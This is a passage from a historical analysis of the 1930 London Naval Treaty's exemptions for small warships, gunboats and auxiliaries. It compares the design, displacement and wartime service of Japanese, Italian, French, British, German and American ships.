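Kobayashi partly blames the naval treaties for both accidents, since limits on total tonnage encouraged the navy to put too many weapons on each ship. This is persuasive for the Chidori class, which existed because of the quota, but much weaker for the two destroyers. He notes that ships of their class had been in service for seven years, so the navy had designed them before any treaty limited destroyers. Japanese designers were overloading light hulls before the London treaty gave them a new reason to.

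The navy cancelled the other sixteen Chidori boats and completed eight boats of a new design, the Ōtori class. Navypedia lists three 12 cm guns, three torpedo tubes and a speed of 30.5 knots, so the Ōtori boats were slightly better armed than the rebuilt Chidori boats and about as fast as the originals. Their standard displacement was 840 tons. Japanese designers had found that a stable boat with this speed and armament needed 40 per cent more weight than the treaty's 600-ton limit allowed.

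### Italian, French and British designs

Italy, France and Britain chose different combinations of weapons and speed within the same 600-ton limit. The table compares their boats with the Chidori class as first completed.

| | Chidori (Japan) | Spica (Italy) | La Melpomène (France) | Kingfisher (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number built | 4 | 32 | 12 | 9 |
| Displacement sought by designers (tons) | 600 | 600 | 600 | under 600 |
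| Published displacement (tons) | 527 | 605 | 600 | 510 to 580 |
| Probable actual displacement (tons) | 557 or more | 605 to 670 | about 670 | 510 to 580 |
| Main guns | three 127 mm | three 100 mm | two 100 mm | one 102 mm |
| Torpedo tubes | four 533 mm | four 450 mm | two 550 mm | none |
| Speed (knots) | 30 | 34 | 34.5 | 20 |
| Engine power (horsepower) | 11,000 | 19,000 | 22,000 | 3,600 |

All the displacements are standard displacements. The published figures come from magazines and reference works, not treaty declarations.

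For the Italian and French boats, the table converts metric tons into long tons. The treaty's limit of 600 long tons equals 610 metric tons, which is the figure Warshipsresearch (2017), a blog that summarises old naval magazines, gives for *La Melpomène*. Warshipsresearch's *Italian torpedo boat Spica launched* (2017) reproduces an Italian magazine notice from October 1934 that lists the *Spica* at 615 metric tons, or 605 long tons. Readers who took these figures for long tons would have thought that both countries had openly exceeded the limit, but the French figure matched it and the Italian one was less than 1 per cent above it.

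France and Italy had not accepted quotas, so neither needed the exemption. Comando Supremo's *Background of the Spica Torpedo Boats*, an article on a website about the Italian armed forces, attributes the Italian design to politics, cost and Italy's position in the Mediterranean. A torpedo boat was cheaper than a destroyer, and the Mediterranean's short distances reduced the need for fuel. These are good reasons to build small, but they would apply just as well to a boat of 700 tons.

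The choice of 600 tons makes more sense as insurance against a later quota. The French timing fits this explanation. Navypedia's *La Melpomène torpedo boats (1936–1938)* traces eight of the twelve French boats to the 1931 building programme, when an agreement on quotas still looked possible. Italy did not lay down its first two boats until 1933, and its later ones were heavier. By then, Italian designers seem to have worried less about the limit.

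The French boats' armament also changed, and perhaps their purpose. According to Navypedia, they were originally planned as escorts for the Mediterranean, with two 75 mm guns and four small torpedo tubes. The finished boats had 100 mm guns and two much larger tubes. A German magazine article of September 1937, summarised by Warshipsresearch, said they looked like submarine chasers because they had underwater listening equipment and hulls strong enough to ram a submarine. This was an outsider's guess, but it fits the original plan for an escort.

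These boats manoeuvred well, but Navypedia rates their stability as very poor and their behaviour in rough seas as inadequate. One, *Branlebas*, sank in a storm off the south coast of England in December 1940. It was serving far from the sea France had designed it for, but a warship should still be able to survive a winter in the Channel.

The Italian boats ran short of fuel because their small hulls had little room for it. According to *Torpedo Boats*, a page on a website about the Italian navy, the navy later realised that such ships needed to stay at sea longer and built the Pegaso class, four larger escorts that carried more fuel.

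Britain built a much less ambitious ship on a hull of the same size. The Admiralty wanted a vessel to escort coastal shipping and attack submarines. Its design papers for the Kingfisher class, now in the National Maritime Museum's *Ships Cover for Kingfisher class patrol vessels (1935-38)*, begin in February 1932. Navypedia lists one 4-inch gun, depth charges and no torpedoes. Submarines of the time were slow underwater, so 20 knots was enough to hunt them. Reaching that speed took only a sixth of La Melpomène's engine power, which left more of the ship's weight for other things.

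With one 4-inch gun, no torpedoes and a speed of 20 knots, Britain's Kingfishers also met the conditions of clause (b), so they would have been exempt at any size up to 2,000 tons. The exemption for smaller vessels, which is the usual explanation for keeping them below 600 tons, therefore cannot be the whole reason. Economy is a likelier one, although the Admiralty may also have wanted to keep the option of a faster version. The small hull restricted the ships' range, and they spent much of the war with convoys on Britain's east coast.

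### Actual weights

The Kingfisher class is the clearest case of a design that stayed within the limit. Wikipedia's *Kingfisher-class sloop* gives 510, 530 and 580 tons for its three groups of three ships. A rough calculation from Navypedia's figures supports this. The ships displaced 740 to 745 tons fully loaded, including 160 to 172 tons of fuel, which leaves at most 585 tons without fuel. Standard displacement is lower still, because it also excludes the reserve water for the boilers.

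It is less certain that the Chidori boats were ever below 600 tons. Navypedia lists them at 535 tons as completed, which is hard to reconcile with Kobayashi's account, in which the yard found *Chidori* 30 tons over its 527-ton design and then added bulges. Unless the yard also removed something heavy, the boat must have weighed at least 557 tons. Some accounts put the excess at about 90 tons, which would have brought the boat to roughly 618 tons and made it legally a destroyer.

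The same check is inconclusive here because the sources disagree about what the 737 metric tons included. Navypedia treats this as the fully loaded weight, so removing the fuel leaves at most 578 long tons. Kojima treats it as the weight on trials, when Japanese warships normally carried two-thirds of their fuel, so removing that fuel would leave up to 627 long tons. Japan may therefore have accidentally exceeded the limit with boats designed to be well below it.

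*Torpedo Boats* reports that Italy's first group of boats came close to 600 tons and that later groups reached 642, 652 and 679. If these are metric tons, they convert to 632, 642 and 668 long tons, close to the rounded figures of 630, 640 and 670 in other references. The first boats may have come out slightly heavy by mistake. The three later increases look more like a choice, which would have been lawful because Italy had no quota for the boats to count against.

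Military Wiki's *Spica class torpedo boat* gives a much higher figure of 795 tons. It also lists ten 20 mm anti-aircraft guns, far more light guns than the *Spica* had in 1934, so the figure probably describes a boat after wartime additions. The figure is therefore poor evidence that Italy lied about the original design's tonnage.

Warshipsresearch lists the La Melpomène boats at 610 tons, and Navypedia lists them at 680. If both figures are metric, the higher one puts the boats about 11 per cent above the treaty limit. The change to heavier guns and torpedoes could explain some of the excess. France had no legal reason to hide the difference, and the lower figure may be the designed weight, which reference books kept printing after the boats were finished.

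Germany exceeded the limit by more than either. It had not signed the London treaty, but a 1935 agreement with Britain restricted its navy to 35 per cent of British tonnage, so it too had a reason to build boats that might not count towards its total. The German navy tried to design a 600-ton ocean-going torpedo boat that could reach 35 knots, but this proved impossible. The speed required high-pressure boilers of a type already giving trouble in German destroyers, and the narrow hull left mechanics too little space to maintain them.

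The result was the Type 35, a class of twelve boats with a standard displacement of 859 tons, 43 per cent above the 600-ton target. Each had six torpedo tubes but only one 10.5 cm gun, and the boats rarely did the work they were designed for. German shipyards laid down the first in November 1936, about seven weeks before the exemption expired, and completed it only after the war had begun. By then the limit no longer had legal force, and the navy had little to gain by claiming that the boats met it.

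There is good evidence of a false figure for only one of these designs, the Ōtori class. A June 1943 identification sheet from the American navy's Division of Naval Intelligence treated the Chidori and Ōtori classes as identical apart from their bridges and gave their standard displacement as 527 to 595 tons. The actual figure for the Ōtori class was 840 tons, according to Navypedia.

The lower number on the American sheet matches the design displacement of the Chidori class to the ton. An outside observer was very unlikely to estimate it that precisely, so the Americans were probably repeating a figure that Japan had published. The 595 tons is most likely the published figure for the Ōtori class, just below the 600-ton limit. It could instead refer to the rebuilt Chidori boats, which would have weighed about that much after the changes to their guns and ballast.

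The sheet's dimensions do not resolve this. Its length of 268 feet 6 inches fits the Chidori class, while the Ōtori boats were about 290 feet long. American analysts may have assumed that Japan was still building the same boat. Deliberate deception is the best explanation, but it is unproven without a Japanese announcement of the 595 tons. If Japan did publish that number for the Ōtori class, it left out 245 tons, or 29 per cent of the ship's real weight, which is too much to explain by different ideas about how much food and ammunition to count.

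At 840 tons, with torpedoes and a speed of 30 knots, an Ōtori boat was a destroyer under the treaty. All eight would have used 6,720 tons, or about 6 per cent of Japan's destroyer quota. But the quotas covered only ships completed by the end of 1936, when the first Ōtori boats were just entering service, so any breach would have been smaller.

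## Sloops and gunboats of up to 2,000 tons

Clause (b) of Article 8 let a navy build warships more than three times the size of an exempt torpedo boat, provided they were slow and lightly gunned and carried no torpedoes. The United States designed two gunboats, *Erie* and *Charleston*, up to these limits. French, British and Japanese ships also qualified, but their designers had mostly chosen similar characteristics for other reasons.

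### What the tests cost a designer

The engines and boilers needed for high speed take up much of a small ship's weight. The French torpedo boat *La Melpomène* needed 22,000 horsepower to drive about 600 tons at 34.5 knots, or 37 horsepower per ton. *Erie* reached 20 knots with 6,200 horsepower, about 3 per ton. A designer who accepted the lower speed could therefore use most of the weight of a fast ship's machinery for guns, fuel, living space or protection.

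Clause (b) also did not limit armour, mines or aircraft, so only weight and money restricted them. Armour could take up a considerable share of the weight. A square foot of steel one inch thick weighs about 41 pounds, and *Erie*'s main deck was up to 1¼ inches thick. If plating of that thickness covered 150 feet of the ship at its full width (the length is a guess), it weighed about 140 tons, or 7 per cent of the 2,000-ton limit.

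The ban on torpedoes mattered more than the limits on guns. Only torpedoes allowed a small surface ship to sink a battleship, because 6-inch shells could not pierce a battleship's main armour. The four-gun rule kept a sloop's firepower well below a cruiser's. *Erie*'s guns each fired a 105-pound shell (Eger, 2014, *Warship Wednesday Sept 17, the slow gunboats of the Canal*), so a salvo from all four weighed 420 pounds. An American Brooklyn-class cruiser had fifteen guns of the same calibre and could fire 1,575 pounds of the same shells in one salvo.

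### How close Erie came to the limits

The American design matched the treaty's figures almost exactly. *U.S.S. Erie*, a specification sheet on a website about the ship, lists a design displacement of 2,000 tons, four 6-inch guns and a maximum speed of 20 knots. According to The Naval Review, a British professional journal, the class "skilfully exploited" the treaty's limits.

The four-gun rule weakened the ship's defence against aircraft. Navypedia's *Erie patrol gunboats (1936)* explains that the designers could not fit 5-inch anti-aircraft guns in addition to the 6-inch guns. Even with more space, a fifth gun above 3 inches would have ended the exemption. The navy instead installed four mounts with four 1.1-inch guns each. These did not count towards the limit, but Eger reports that many considered the mount the worst anti-aircraft weapon the navy ever used.

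The 6-inch guns were heavy for a ship of this size. A reader whose father had served on *Erie* told Eger that the crew had to fill ballast tanks before firing a broadside. After the war, the navy removed all but one of *Charleston*'s 6-inch guns and transferred the ship to a training academy. With so much less weight high up, its metacentric height increased, and it rolled so violently in rough water that most of the cadets were seasick. A ship with too much stability snaps back upright quickly, which is uncomfortable but much safer than having too little, as *Tomozuru* did.

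American officers debated whether the treaty allowed armour, since a gunboat was supposed to be a minor combatant. They decided that it did, and the wording of clause (b) supports them. *Erie* had a 3½-inch armour belt along its sides over vital spaces, 1-inch gun shields and a conning tower with 4-inch armour, from which the captain could command in battle. Navypedia lists the armour beside the ammunition magazines as 2 to 3 inches thick.

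The ship also carried a floatplane, at the insistence of Admiral William Pratt, who became head of the American navy in September 1930. There was no room for a catapult, so a crane had to lower the aircraft into the sea before it could take off. According to raytodd.blog's *The Loss of the USS Erie* (2026), the navy removed the floatplanes from both ships in 1938 because the aircraft were difficult to handle. It later reversed the decision, apparently because patrolling had been harder for *Erie* without one. When the ship searched for a German freighter off Central America in October 1939, other aircraft had to find the freighter.

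It is less clear that *Erie* weighed 2,000 tons. The specification sheet gives 2,830 tons in service, and Navypedia lists 489 tons of fuel, which leaves about 2,340 tons. Reserve feed water is unlikely to account for the remaining 340-ton excess. The sheet includes changes up to September 1942, when the ship had more light guns and a radar, so some of the excess came from later additions. Ballast water may explain more of it.

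*Erie*'s design, at exactly 2,000 tons, left no margin for error, and the plans went through at least five revisions during construction. The ship may well have been over the limit when it entered service, which would have made it legally a light cruiser.

### What the American navy wanted

Pratt had been the senior naval adviser to the American delegation in London. *Ship History*, an account on the same website as the specifications, reports that he argued for a limit of 20 knots when the proposal was 18. It suggests that he wanted these ships to replace cruisers in screening the battle line, which then cruised at up to 20 knots. A screen is a ring of smaller ships that protects the main force from submarines and destroyers. *Ship History* also cites a design history of American cruisers that describes the new class as a way to persuade Britain to accept a lower cruiser quota. Both explanations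 could be true, since a navy that gave up cruisers would want other ships to do their less demanding work.

In January 1931 Pratt asked for preliminary designs of a gunboat for Central America. Japan's invasion of Manchuria later that year persuaded him that such ships would be useful in the Far East too. The General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised on ship designs, considered at least seven schemes over almost two years. Its members debated whether the ship should have 5-inch or 6-inch guns, whether it should have steam or diesel engines, and whether to call it a gunboat or use the milder word "sloop".

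Captain Royal Ingersoll, head of fleet training, listed many possible roles for the ship. It could escort convoys, support landings, fight armed merchant ships, lay mines, screen the fleet against submarines and destroyers, and rescue airmen near the slower aircraft carriers. He also suggested that it could support destroyer attacks, which seems implausible because it was at least 10 knots slower than the destroyers. Some of these roles look like justifications for a ship that the navy's most senior officer already wanted.

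*Erie*'s peacetime work was closer to the original request. The ship had suites for a captain and an admiral, guest cabins, berths for 44 marines and an open deck that the crew could cover with awnings for receptions. From 1938 it was based at the Panama Canal and made goodwill visits to ports in Central and South America. The previous American gunboats of comparable size, the Asheville class of 1917–19, did similar work. They displaced 1,575 tons, carried three 4-inch guns and had a speed of 12 knots. Without the treaty, the navy might have replaced its old gunboats with similar ships, since *Erie*'s four 6-inch guns and armour belt made more sense on a substitute cruiser.

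### Why there were only two

The treaty would have let the United States build a hundred of these ships. Navypedia says the country stopped at two because they were too expensive for peacetime, but cites no evidence. The cost figures partly support this explanation. Eger puts the budget at about $4 million per ship, while the navy told Congress in 1937 that *Erie* had cost $6,047,216, including its armour, guns and ammunition. The Coast Guard built seven cutters to the same basic design for about 30 per cent less, using 5-inch guns and other economies.

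Cost was only part of the reason for the decision. The exemption could still have made an expensive gunboat worthwhile if the American navy had run out of quota, but the navy was short of money instead. Pratt told Congress in December 1930 that the navy would not build up to the treaty limits before 1936, and that doing so would cost more than $1 billion. President Hoover then authorised no new ships during his term. With so much unused quota, the navy gained little from a ship that did not count towards it. If it had money for another warship, it could build a destroyer, which had torpedoes and could keep up with the fleet.

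The two gunboats were built partly to relieve unemployment. In June 1933 President Roosevelt approved $238 million of public works money for 32 warships, including *Erie* and *Charleston*, after supporters had argued that 85 per cent of shipbuilding costs went on labour. Pratt, the class's main advocate, retired the same year. The New York yard did not mount *Erie*'s 6-inch guns until October 1936, less than three months before the quotas expired and the exemption lost its purpose.

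Japan was in the opposite position with its torpedo boats, since it had the money but not the quota.

### French, British and Japanese ships

A ship designed around a limit should come close to it and be newer than the limit. The table applies this test to ships from four navies. Two British classes show the range of sloops Britain was building in the early 1930s.

| | Clause (b) | Erie (United States) | Bougainville (France) | Shoreham (Britain) | Grimsby (Britain) | Itsukushima (Japan) |
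|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First ship laid down | 1930 (treaty signed) | 1934 | 1929 | 1929 | 1933 | 1928 |
| Standard displacement (tons) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,938 | 1,105 | 990 | 1,970 |
| Guns above 3 inches | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Largest gun (inches) | 6.1 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Torpedo tubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed (knots) | 20 | 20 | 15.5 | about 16 | 16.5 | 17 |
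| Aircraft | no limit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mines | no limit | some provision | 50 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Only *Erie* passes both parts of the test. *Itsukushima* was 30 tons below the size limit, but the Japanese navy completed it in December 1929, four months before the treaty. The navy had wanted a 3,000-ton minelayer and reduced it to 2,000 tons because of its budget. Its closeness to the treaty limit was a coincidence, and nothing else about the ship suggests a treaty design.

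*Itsukushima* still benefited from the exemption, because with 5.5-inch guns on 1,970 tons it would otherwise have counted as a cruiser. Japan therefore had an interest in leaving mines out of the characteristics forbidden by clause (b), though this does not show that its delegates asked for the omission.

The Bougainville class was also older than the treaty. The French navy ordered one of these avisos under its 1927 budget, and shipyards laid down the first two in November 1929. The navy wanted ships that could spend long periods in distant colonies, so the designers put range and comfort in the tropics first. Diesel engines gave them a range of 9,000 nautical miles at 14 knots. The ships had insulated crew quarters, air conditioning and room for an admiral and his staff, much like *Erie*. Their armour was at most a quarter of an inch thick, enough to stop bullets and splinters but not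 shells from another warship.

The claim that the drafters wrote clause (b) around the *Bougainville* class, which also appears on raytodd.blog, does not fit the speed limit. *Bougainville* reached only 17.5 knots on trials, so the 18-knot limit first proposed in London would have been high enough for the French. The limit was raised to 20 knots for the Americans. Eight of the class entered service by 1940, and France would probably have built much the same ships without any treaty.

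British sloops were about half the permitted size. The Admiralty wanted many inexpensive ships that could patrol the empire in peacetime and sweep mines or escort convoys in war, and it accepted a speed of about 16 knots for that work. The exemption had little visible influence on the sloops' design. They came up against one of clause (b)'s limits only later, when designers wanted more than four guns.

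### What 20 knots allowed

A cruiser of the period could exceed 30 knots, so it could catch a 20-knot sloop, choose the range at which to fight and break off at will. The sloop could not do the same to a cruiser, however thick its armour, but it could still catch nearly all merchant ships, which is mainly what a patrol vessel needed to do.

An escort must be faster than the ships it protects. If it stops for half an hour to search for a submarine, a merchant convoy moving at 9 knots gets 4.5 nautical miles ahead. A 20-knot escort closes that gap at 11 knots and is back in position in about 25 minutes.

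A battle fleet at 18 knots gets 9 nautical miles ahead in the same half hour. The 20-knot escort closes at only 2 knots, so it needs four and a half hours to return, while a 35-knot destroyer needs about half an hour. If the fleet is making 20 knots, the 20-knot escort never catches up.

This makes Pratt's idea of using the gunboats to screen battleships doubtful, but not absurd. Fleets often cruised slowly to save fuel, and with the fleet at 12 knots, *Erie* could have regained its position in 45 minutes. The two knots that Pratt won in London also mattered, because an 18-knot escort could never have caught up with an 18-knot fleet.

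The limit became more restrictive as battleships got faster. Howard Fletcher and Mandell Rosenblatt, who led the work on *Erie*'s plans, also helped design the battleship *North Carolina*, which entered service in 1941 and had a top speed of about 27 knots, faster than *Erie*. Eger points out that the two gunboats were among the slowest ships in the navy, while the cutters based on them were the fastest in the Coast Guard.

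### Exempt ships at war

The two American gunboats spent the war mainly on patrol and escort duty, as would be expected from their speed. *Charleston* completed 130 escort missions in the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, with 253 ships in its convoys. It also shelled Japanese positions on shore. The German submarine U-163 torpedoed *Erie* off Curaçao on 12 November 1942, while the gunboat was escorting a slow Caribbean convoy. The crew ran the burning ship aground, but it capsized three weeks later in Willemstad harbour.

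*Itsukushima* laid mines in the Philippines at the start of the Pacific war. It then supported landings in Borneo and escorted convoys until a Dutch submarine sank it in October 1944. None of these three ships fought in a battle between main fleets.

The speed limit does not fully explain this. The French and British ships were slower than clause (b) required, so they would have been unsuited to fleet work under any plausible limit. *Erie* is better evidence of the limit's effect, because its designers used the full 20 knots and its supporters hoped to use it with the fleet. Its wartime employment suggests that the limit worked, although two ships are very little evidence. The navy was also short of escorts and would have needed *Erie* for convoys even if it had been somewhat faster.

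Slow ships could still fight other warships where no large fleet was present. In November 1940, during fighting between French factions in Gabon, the Free French *Savorgnan de Brazza* wrecked its sister ship *Bougainville*. In January 1941, two more of the class joined the light cruiser *Lamotte-Picquet* in attacking Thai warships off Koh Chang. The Thai ships were at anchor, so the sloops' low speed mattered little, and their 5.5-inch guns were useful.

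Escort duty could also expose a sloop to faster enemies. In March 1942 the Australian Grimsby-class sloop *Yarra* was escorting three ships away from Java when three Japanese heavy cruisers and two destroyers caught them. *Yarra* laid smoke and turned towards the cruisers to give the others time to escape. Its speed of 16.5 knots gave it no chance of getting away, and the Japanese sank all four ships.

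## Auxiliaries and the listed special vessels

Clause (c) of Article 8 exempted tenders, transports and supply ships of any size, provided they were slow, lightly armed and unarmoured. Some ships already in service did similar work but could not meet those conditions, and others were hard to classify. The negotiators listed these ships by name in Annex III, which has 57 entries with a combined displacement of 243,091 tons.

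### Why auxiliaries had no size limit

Extra tonnage lets a warship carry more guns, thicker armour or more powerful engines, but in an auxiliary it mostly adds room for cargo. A 10,000-ton tanker delivers more oil than a 5,000-ton one but is no more dangerous to an enemy cruiser. Tenders had to be big because each was a floating workshop and store for a group of destroyers or submarines. The American tenders in Annex III displaced between 7,150 and 12,450 tons, and the British submarine depot ship *Medway* displaced 15,000.

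If clause (b)'s limit of 2,000 tons had applied to auxiliaries too, the larger ones would have competed with cruisers for tonnage. The five American tenders and one transport in Annex III total 65,370 tons, or 46 per cent of the American quota for light cruisers. The Washington Treaty had avoided a similar problem in 1922. It barred new warships above 10,000 tons, other than capital ships and carriers, but exempted ships "not specifically built as fighting ships". The London negotiators kept that phrase and attached nine tests to it.

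Tankers and tenders add to a fleet's strength because they let it fight far from its own harbours. The quotas excluded them, which probably suited the navies that expected to cross an ocean.

### What the nine tests kept out

The treaty gives no reasons for the tests. The middle column of this table infers them from the wording.

| A ship fails if it | Probable target of the test | What still passes |
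|---|---|---|
| mounts a gun above 6.1 inches | a transport armed like a heavy cruiser | a deck strong enough for such a gun |
| mounts more than four guns above 3 inches | a large commerce raider | empty positions for more guns |
| can launch torpedoes, by design or fitting | a torpedo ship described as a tender | a cargo of torpedoes for other ships |
| has a design speed above 20 knots | a supply ship able to work with cruisers | engines with some power in reserve |
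| has armour plate | a ship meant to survive a gun battle | a hull with weight to spare for armour |
| can launch mines, by design or fitting | a large minelayer | a cargo of mines |
| has fittings for aircraft to land on board | a carrier described as an aircraft transport | a hull that could take a flight deck |
| mounts too many catapults | a seaplane carrier | one catapult on the centre line |
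| can launch aircraft and operate more than three at sea | a seaplane carrier | any number of seaplanes, if a crane lowers them into the water |

The tests applied only to weapons that the ship itself could use, so an auxiliary could carry any weapon as cargo. It needed to do so to supply torpedoes to destroyers or mines to a distant base.

The aircraft rules seem to have taken the longest to settle. *Slow Progress*, a press cable sent from London on 12 March 1930, reported that the conference's First Committee had finished with unclassified ships except those that carried aircraft. A month later, the New Zealand Herald's *Naval Conference* (1930) described a strict rule under which every ship built to carry aircraft, other than a true carrier, would count in a combat category. The signed treaty was more lenient and let an auxiliary have a catapult and three aircraft without counting. Either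 the negotiators relaxed the rule in the last days or the newspaper had simplified it.

### Three hard cases

An unarmed tanker designed for 22 knots would fail the speed test even though it cannot fight, because the test is based on the ship's design, not on how the navy uses it.

It is less clear whether a fast tanker that failed clause (c) counted toward the quotas. Article 14 limits "naval combatant vessels", which a tanker is not. Article 12 counts new ships that serve the same purposes as the ships in Annex III, but the annex includes no tankers. A government could therefore have argued that its fast tanker was neither exempt nor limited. The other signatories could have replied, more convincingly, that clause (c) would be pointless if ships that failed it did not count. The navy could avoid the dispute by leaving the tanker in commercial service until a war, because the quotas covered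 only naval ships.

A tender with one catapult on the centre line and three floatplanes is exempt. If it is built with a hangar and workshops for six, it is not exempt even when it sails with three, because the limit is on the number of aircraft a ship is "designed or adapted" to operate. This limit does depend on capacity, but it applies only to ships that can launch aircraft into the air. If the navy removes the catapult and lowers the floatplanes to the water by crane, as the gunboat *Erie* did, the same tender can operate a dozen and remain exempt, though launching them would be slower and need calmer water.

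A transport with its deck strengthened for eight 6-inch guns is also exempt, as long as it mounts no more than four. The Washington Treaty already let governments stiffen the decks of merchant ships in peacetime for guns of up to 6 inches, so a stricter rule would have had the odd effect of restricting naval transports more tightly than ocean liners.

None of the tests would have caught a slow tender with a hull suited to later conversion. In the 1930s, Japan designed several auxiliaries for quick conversion into aircraft carriers.

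The treaty restricted what an old warship could become, but it had no comparable rules for new auxiliaries. The disposal rules in Annex II, which NavWeaps prints with the treaty, removed the means of returning an old warship to service. A navy that turned a cruiser into a hulk had to damage its propeller shafts and main engines beyond repair. Japan had to remove half the boilers and all the torpedo tubes from the light cruisers it kept for training.

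### The ships in Annex III

The five navies used the list for very different ships.

| Tons in Annex III | United States | Japan | British Commonwealth | France | Italy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tenders, depot ships and transports | 65,370 | 0 | 15,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Minelayers | 18,396 | 16,420 | 6,740 | 5,611 | 0 |
| Old cruisers | 0 | 43,690 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitors and former monitors | 2,800 | 0 | 20,800 | 0 | 5,010 |
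| Seaplane carriers | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 4,880 |
| Gunboats, sloops, yachts and despatch vessels | 4,930 | 1,320 | 2,021 | 10,740 | 2,070 |
| Netlayer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,293 | 0 |
| Total | 91,496 | 61,430 | 49,561 | 28,644 | 11,960 |
| Number of entries | 14 | 8 | 7 | 21 | 7 |

Monitors were slow ships that carried one or two very heavy guns for bombarding a coast. Their guns exceeded the 6.1-inch limit, but the ships were of little use in a battle at sea.

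The list added about 17 per cent to the total quotas of the United States and of Japan, but only 9 per cent to Britain's. The American share was mostly ships used as workshops and stores. Japan's was mostly five old armoured cruisers with 8-inch guns. These displaced 43,690 tons, so if they had counted as heavy cruisers they would have used 40 per cent of Japan's heavy-cruiser tonnage and five of the twelve ships it was allowed in that category. They were also at least 25 years old, and Article 12 required Japan to dispose of all five once it had replaced three Kuma-class light cruisers.

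The minelayer *Tokiwa* shows why some ships needed to be listed. It was built in the 1890s as an armoured cruiser, which was enough to disqualify it under clause (c). The Division of Naval Intelligence's *ONI 41-42* (1943) lists two 8-inch and eight 6-inch guns, side armour up to 7 inches, a speed of 21 knots and 450 mines. *Tokiwa* also kept some torpedo tubes until a refit in 1937–38. In 1930 it therefore failed six of the nine tests, passing only the three on aircraft.

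### The French despatch vessels

Seventeen of the French entries are despatch vessels, or avisos, of 600 to 644 tons. They were escorts from the programmes of 1916 and 1917. France's reason for listing them has to be inferred, and their weights and speeds provide some evidence.

Navypedia's *Marne 1st class avisos (sloops) (1917–1918)* gives *Marne* a displacement of 601 metric tons and a speed of 21 knots. Clause (a) exempted ships of up to 610 metric tons at any speed, so *Marne* was exempt. But anyone who compared 601 with the 600-ton limit without converting the units would have thought the ship one ton too heavy for clause (a), and it was one knot too fast for clause (b). France may have listed *Marne* because of that mistake, or to stop other governments from making it. *Marne*'s five sister ships displaced 566 metric tons. Four of them are not in Annex III, presumably because they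 were below 600 in either unit. The fifth, *Aisne*, is listed at 600 tons. It had two funnels like *Marne*, and the French navy may have rated the two ships alike.

Annex III lists the French sloops *Ancre*, *Scarpe* and *Suippe* at 604 tons. Fighting Ships of the World's *Scarpe 1st class avisos (sloops) (1918)* gives the same figure in metric tons, but the treaty used long tons. If France copied metric figures into the list, the ships displaced only 594 long tons and were exempt under the 600-ton limit without being listed. The figure in the reference works is also for normal displacement, which usually includes some fuel, so the standard displacement the treaty used may have been lower still.

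The other twelve ships, at 644 tons, were too heavy for clause (a) even after conversion from metric tons. They seem to have met clause (b), since Navypedia lists two 5.5-inch guns and a speed of 20 knots. But the oil-burning ships of the class exceeded 22 knots on trials, so another government could have claimed that they were designed for more than 20. If that claim had been right, their guns would have made them cruisers.

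Speed does not explain the whole selection. The list includes *Liévin*, a coal-burning ship listed in some records at 18 knots, but omits *Amiens*, a 22-knot ship of the same class that stayed in service until 1949. France may have chosen the ships for administrative reasons unrelated to the tests.

France had no quota, so listing ships could help it only if it accepted one later. The seventeen ships displaced 10,740 tons, about as much as seven 1,500-ton destroyers. France gave up nothing by naming them and most likely did so as a precaution. Italy seems to have been cautious too, since it listed two former monitors of 500 tons each, well under the limit in clause (a).

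### New ships and the two Japanese minelayers

Article 12 closed the list to new ships. Any other ship intended for the same purposes as the listed vessels had to meet the exemption tests in Article 8 or count against the navy's quota. This applied to any ship "constructed, adapted or acquired" for those purposes, so it covered conversions and purchases as well as new ships. Britain could keep the depot ship *Medway* as it was, but a second depot ship would have to pass the tests or count against the quota.

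This was a small burden for tenders, which had little need for armour or a speed above 20 knots, but a serious one for minelayers. Clause (c) excluded them, so a new minelayer could be exempt only under clause (b), at no more than 2,000 tons. A larger one would have counted against cruiser tonnage.

Japan negotiated the only exception, the right to replace *Aso* and *Tokiwa* with two minelayers that met clause (b) in everything but size. Each could displace up to 5,000 tons, and both would become special vessels if Japan completed them before 31 December 1936. Without the exception, two ships of that size would have used 10 per cent of Japan's light-cruiser quota. In return, Japan gave up two larger but much older ships.

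Japan completed one, *Okinoshima*, on 30 September 1936. Navypedia describes the ship as a development of the "cruiser-minelayer" idea Japan first tried in *Itsukushima*, its exempt minelayer of 1,970 tons. *Okinoshima* carried 500 mines, four 5.5-inch guns, a catapult and a seaplane, and had a speed of exactly 20 knots. It also had two 3-inch anti-aircraft guns, which were just small enough not to count towards the limit of four guns.

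The ship used the full gun and speed allowances that Japan had obtained, but not the full tonnage. References put its standard displacement between 4,290 and 4,400 tons, at least 600 tons below the limit. Unlike with the Ōtori torpedo boats, Japan had no obvious reason to publish a false weight for this ship.

*Tokiwa* remained in service until 1945, but this probably did not breach the treaty. Japan had to dispose of the old minelayers when it completed the "replacement vessels", in the plural, and it had completed only one. Even if one new ship was enough to require disposal, Annex II allowed six months to make the old one unfit for war, and that period ran to the end of March 1937, three months after the treaty expired.

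### A list compared with a definition

A list of names avoids arguments about measurement. Once *Tahure* was in Annex III, nobody had to establish whether it displaced 604 tons or 644, or how fast its designers had meant it to go. No shipyard could design a new vessel to fit the list, the way the Americans designed *Erie* to fit clause (b). The signatories also knew when they signed that the list covered 243,091 tons, whereas Article 8 set no limit on total tonnage. Apart from the two Japanese replacements, the list could only shrink as ships wore out.

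But the quality of a list depends on the bargaining behind it. Annex III listed both floating workshops and cruisers with 8-inch guns, and the only principle connecting them is that a government wanted to keep each one. The list also could not adapt to new needs. A navy that wanted another large minelayer after 1930 had to persuade the other governments to amend the annex, but it could build another 20-knot tender without asking anyone.

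The negotiators listed existing ships by name and wrote a definition for future ones. This let them set stricter tests than many serving ships could pass, since no navy had to scrap a tender for carrying too many guns. The list was still not entirely certain, because its last French entry is a netlayer of 2,293 tons with a dash in place of a name.

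## Whether the exemptions weakened the treaty

Critics of Article 8 can argue that it let navies build ships their quotas would not have allowed. This would have weakened the treaty only if exempt ships were useful in a war, navies built them because they were exempt, and navies built enough of them to upset the balance between the quotas. Defenders can argue that the negotiators left out ships too weak to affect the balance, and that trying to count every minesweeper and tanker would have made agreement harder.

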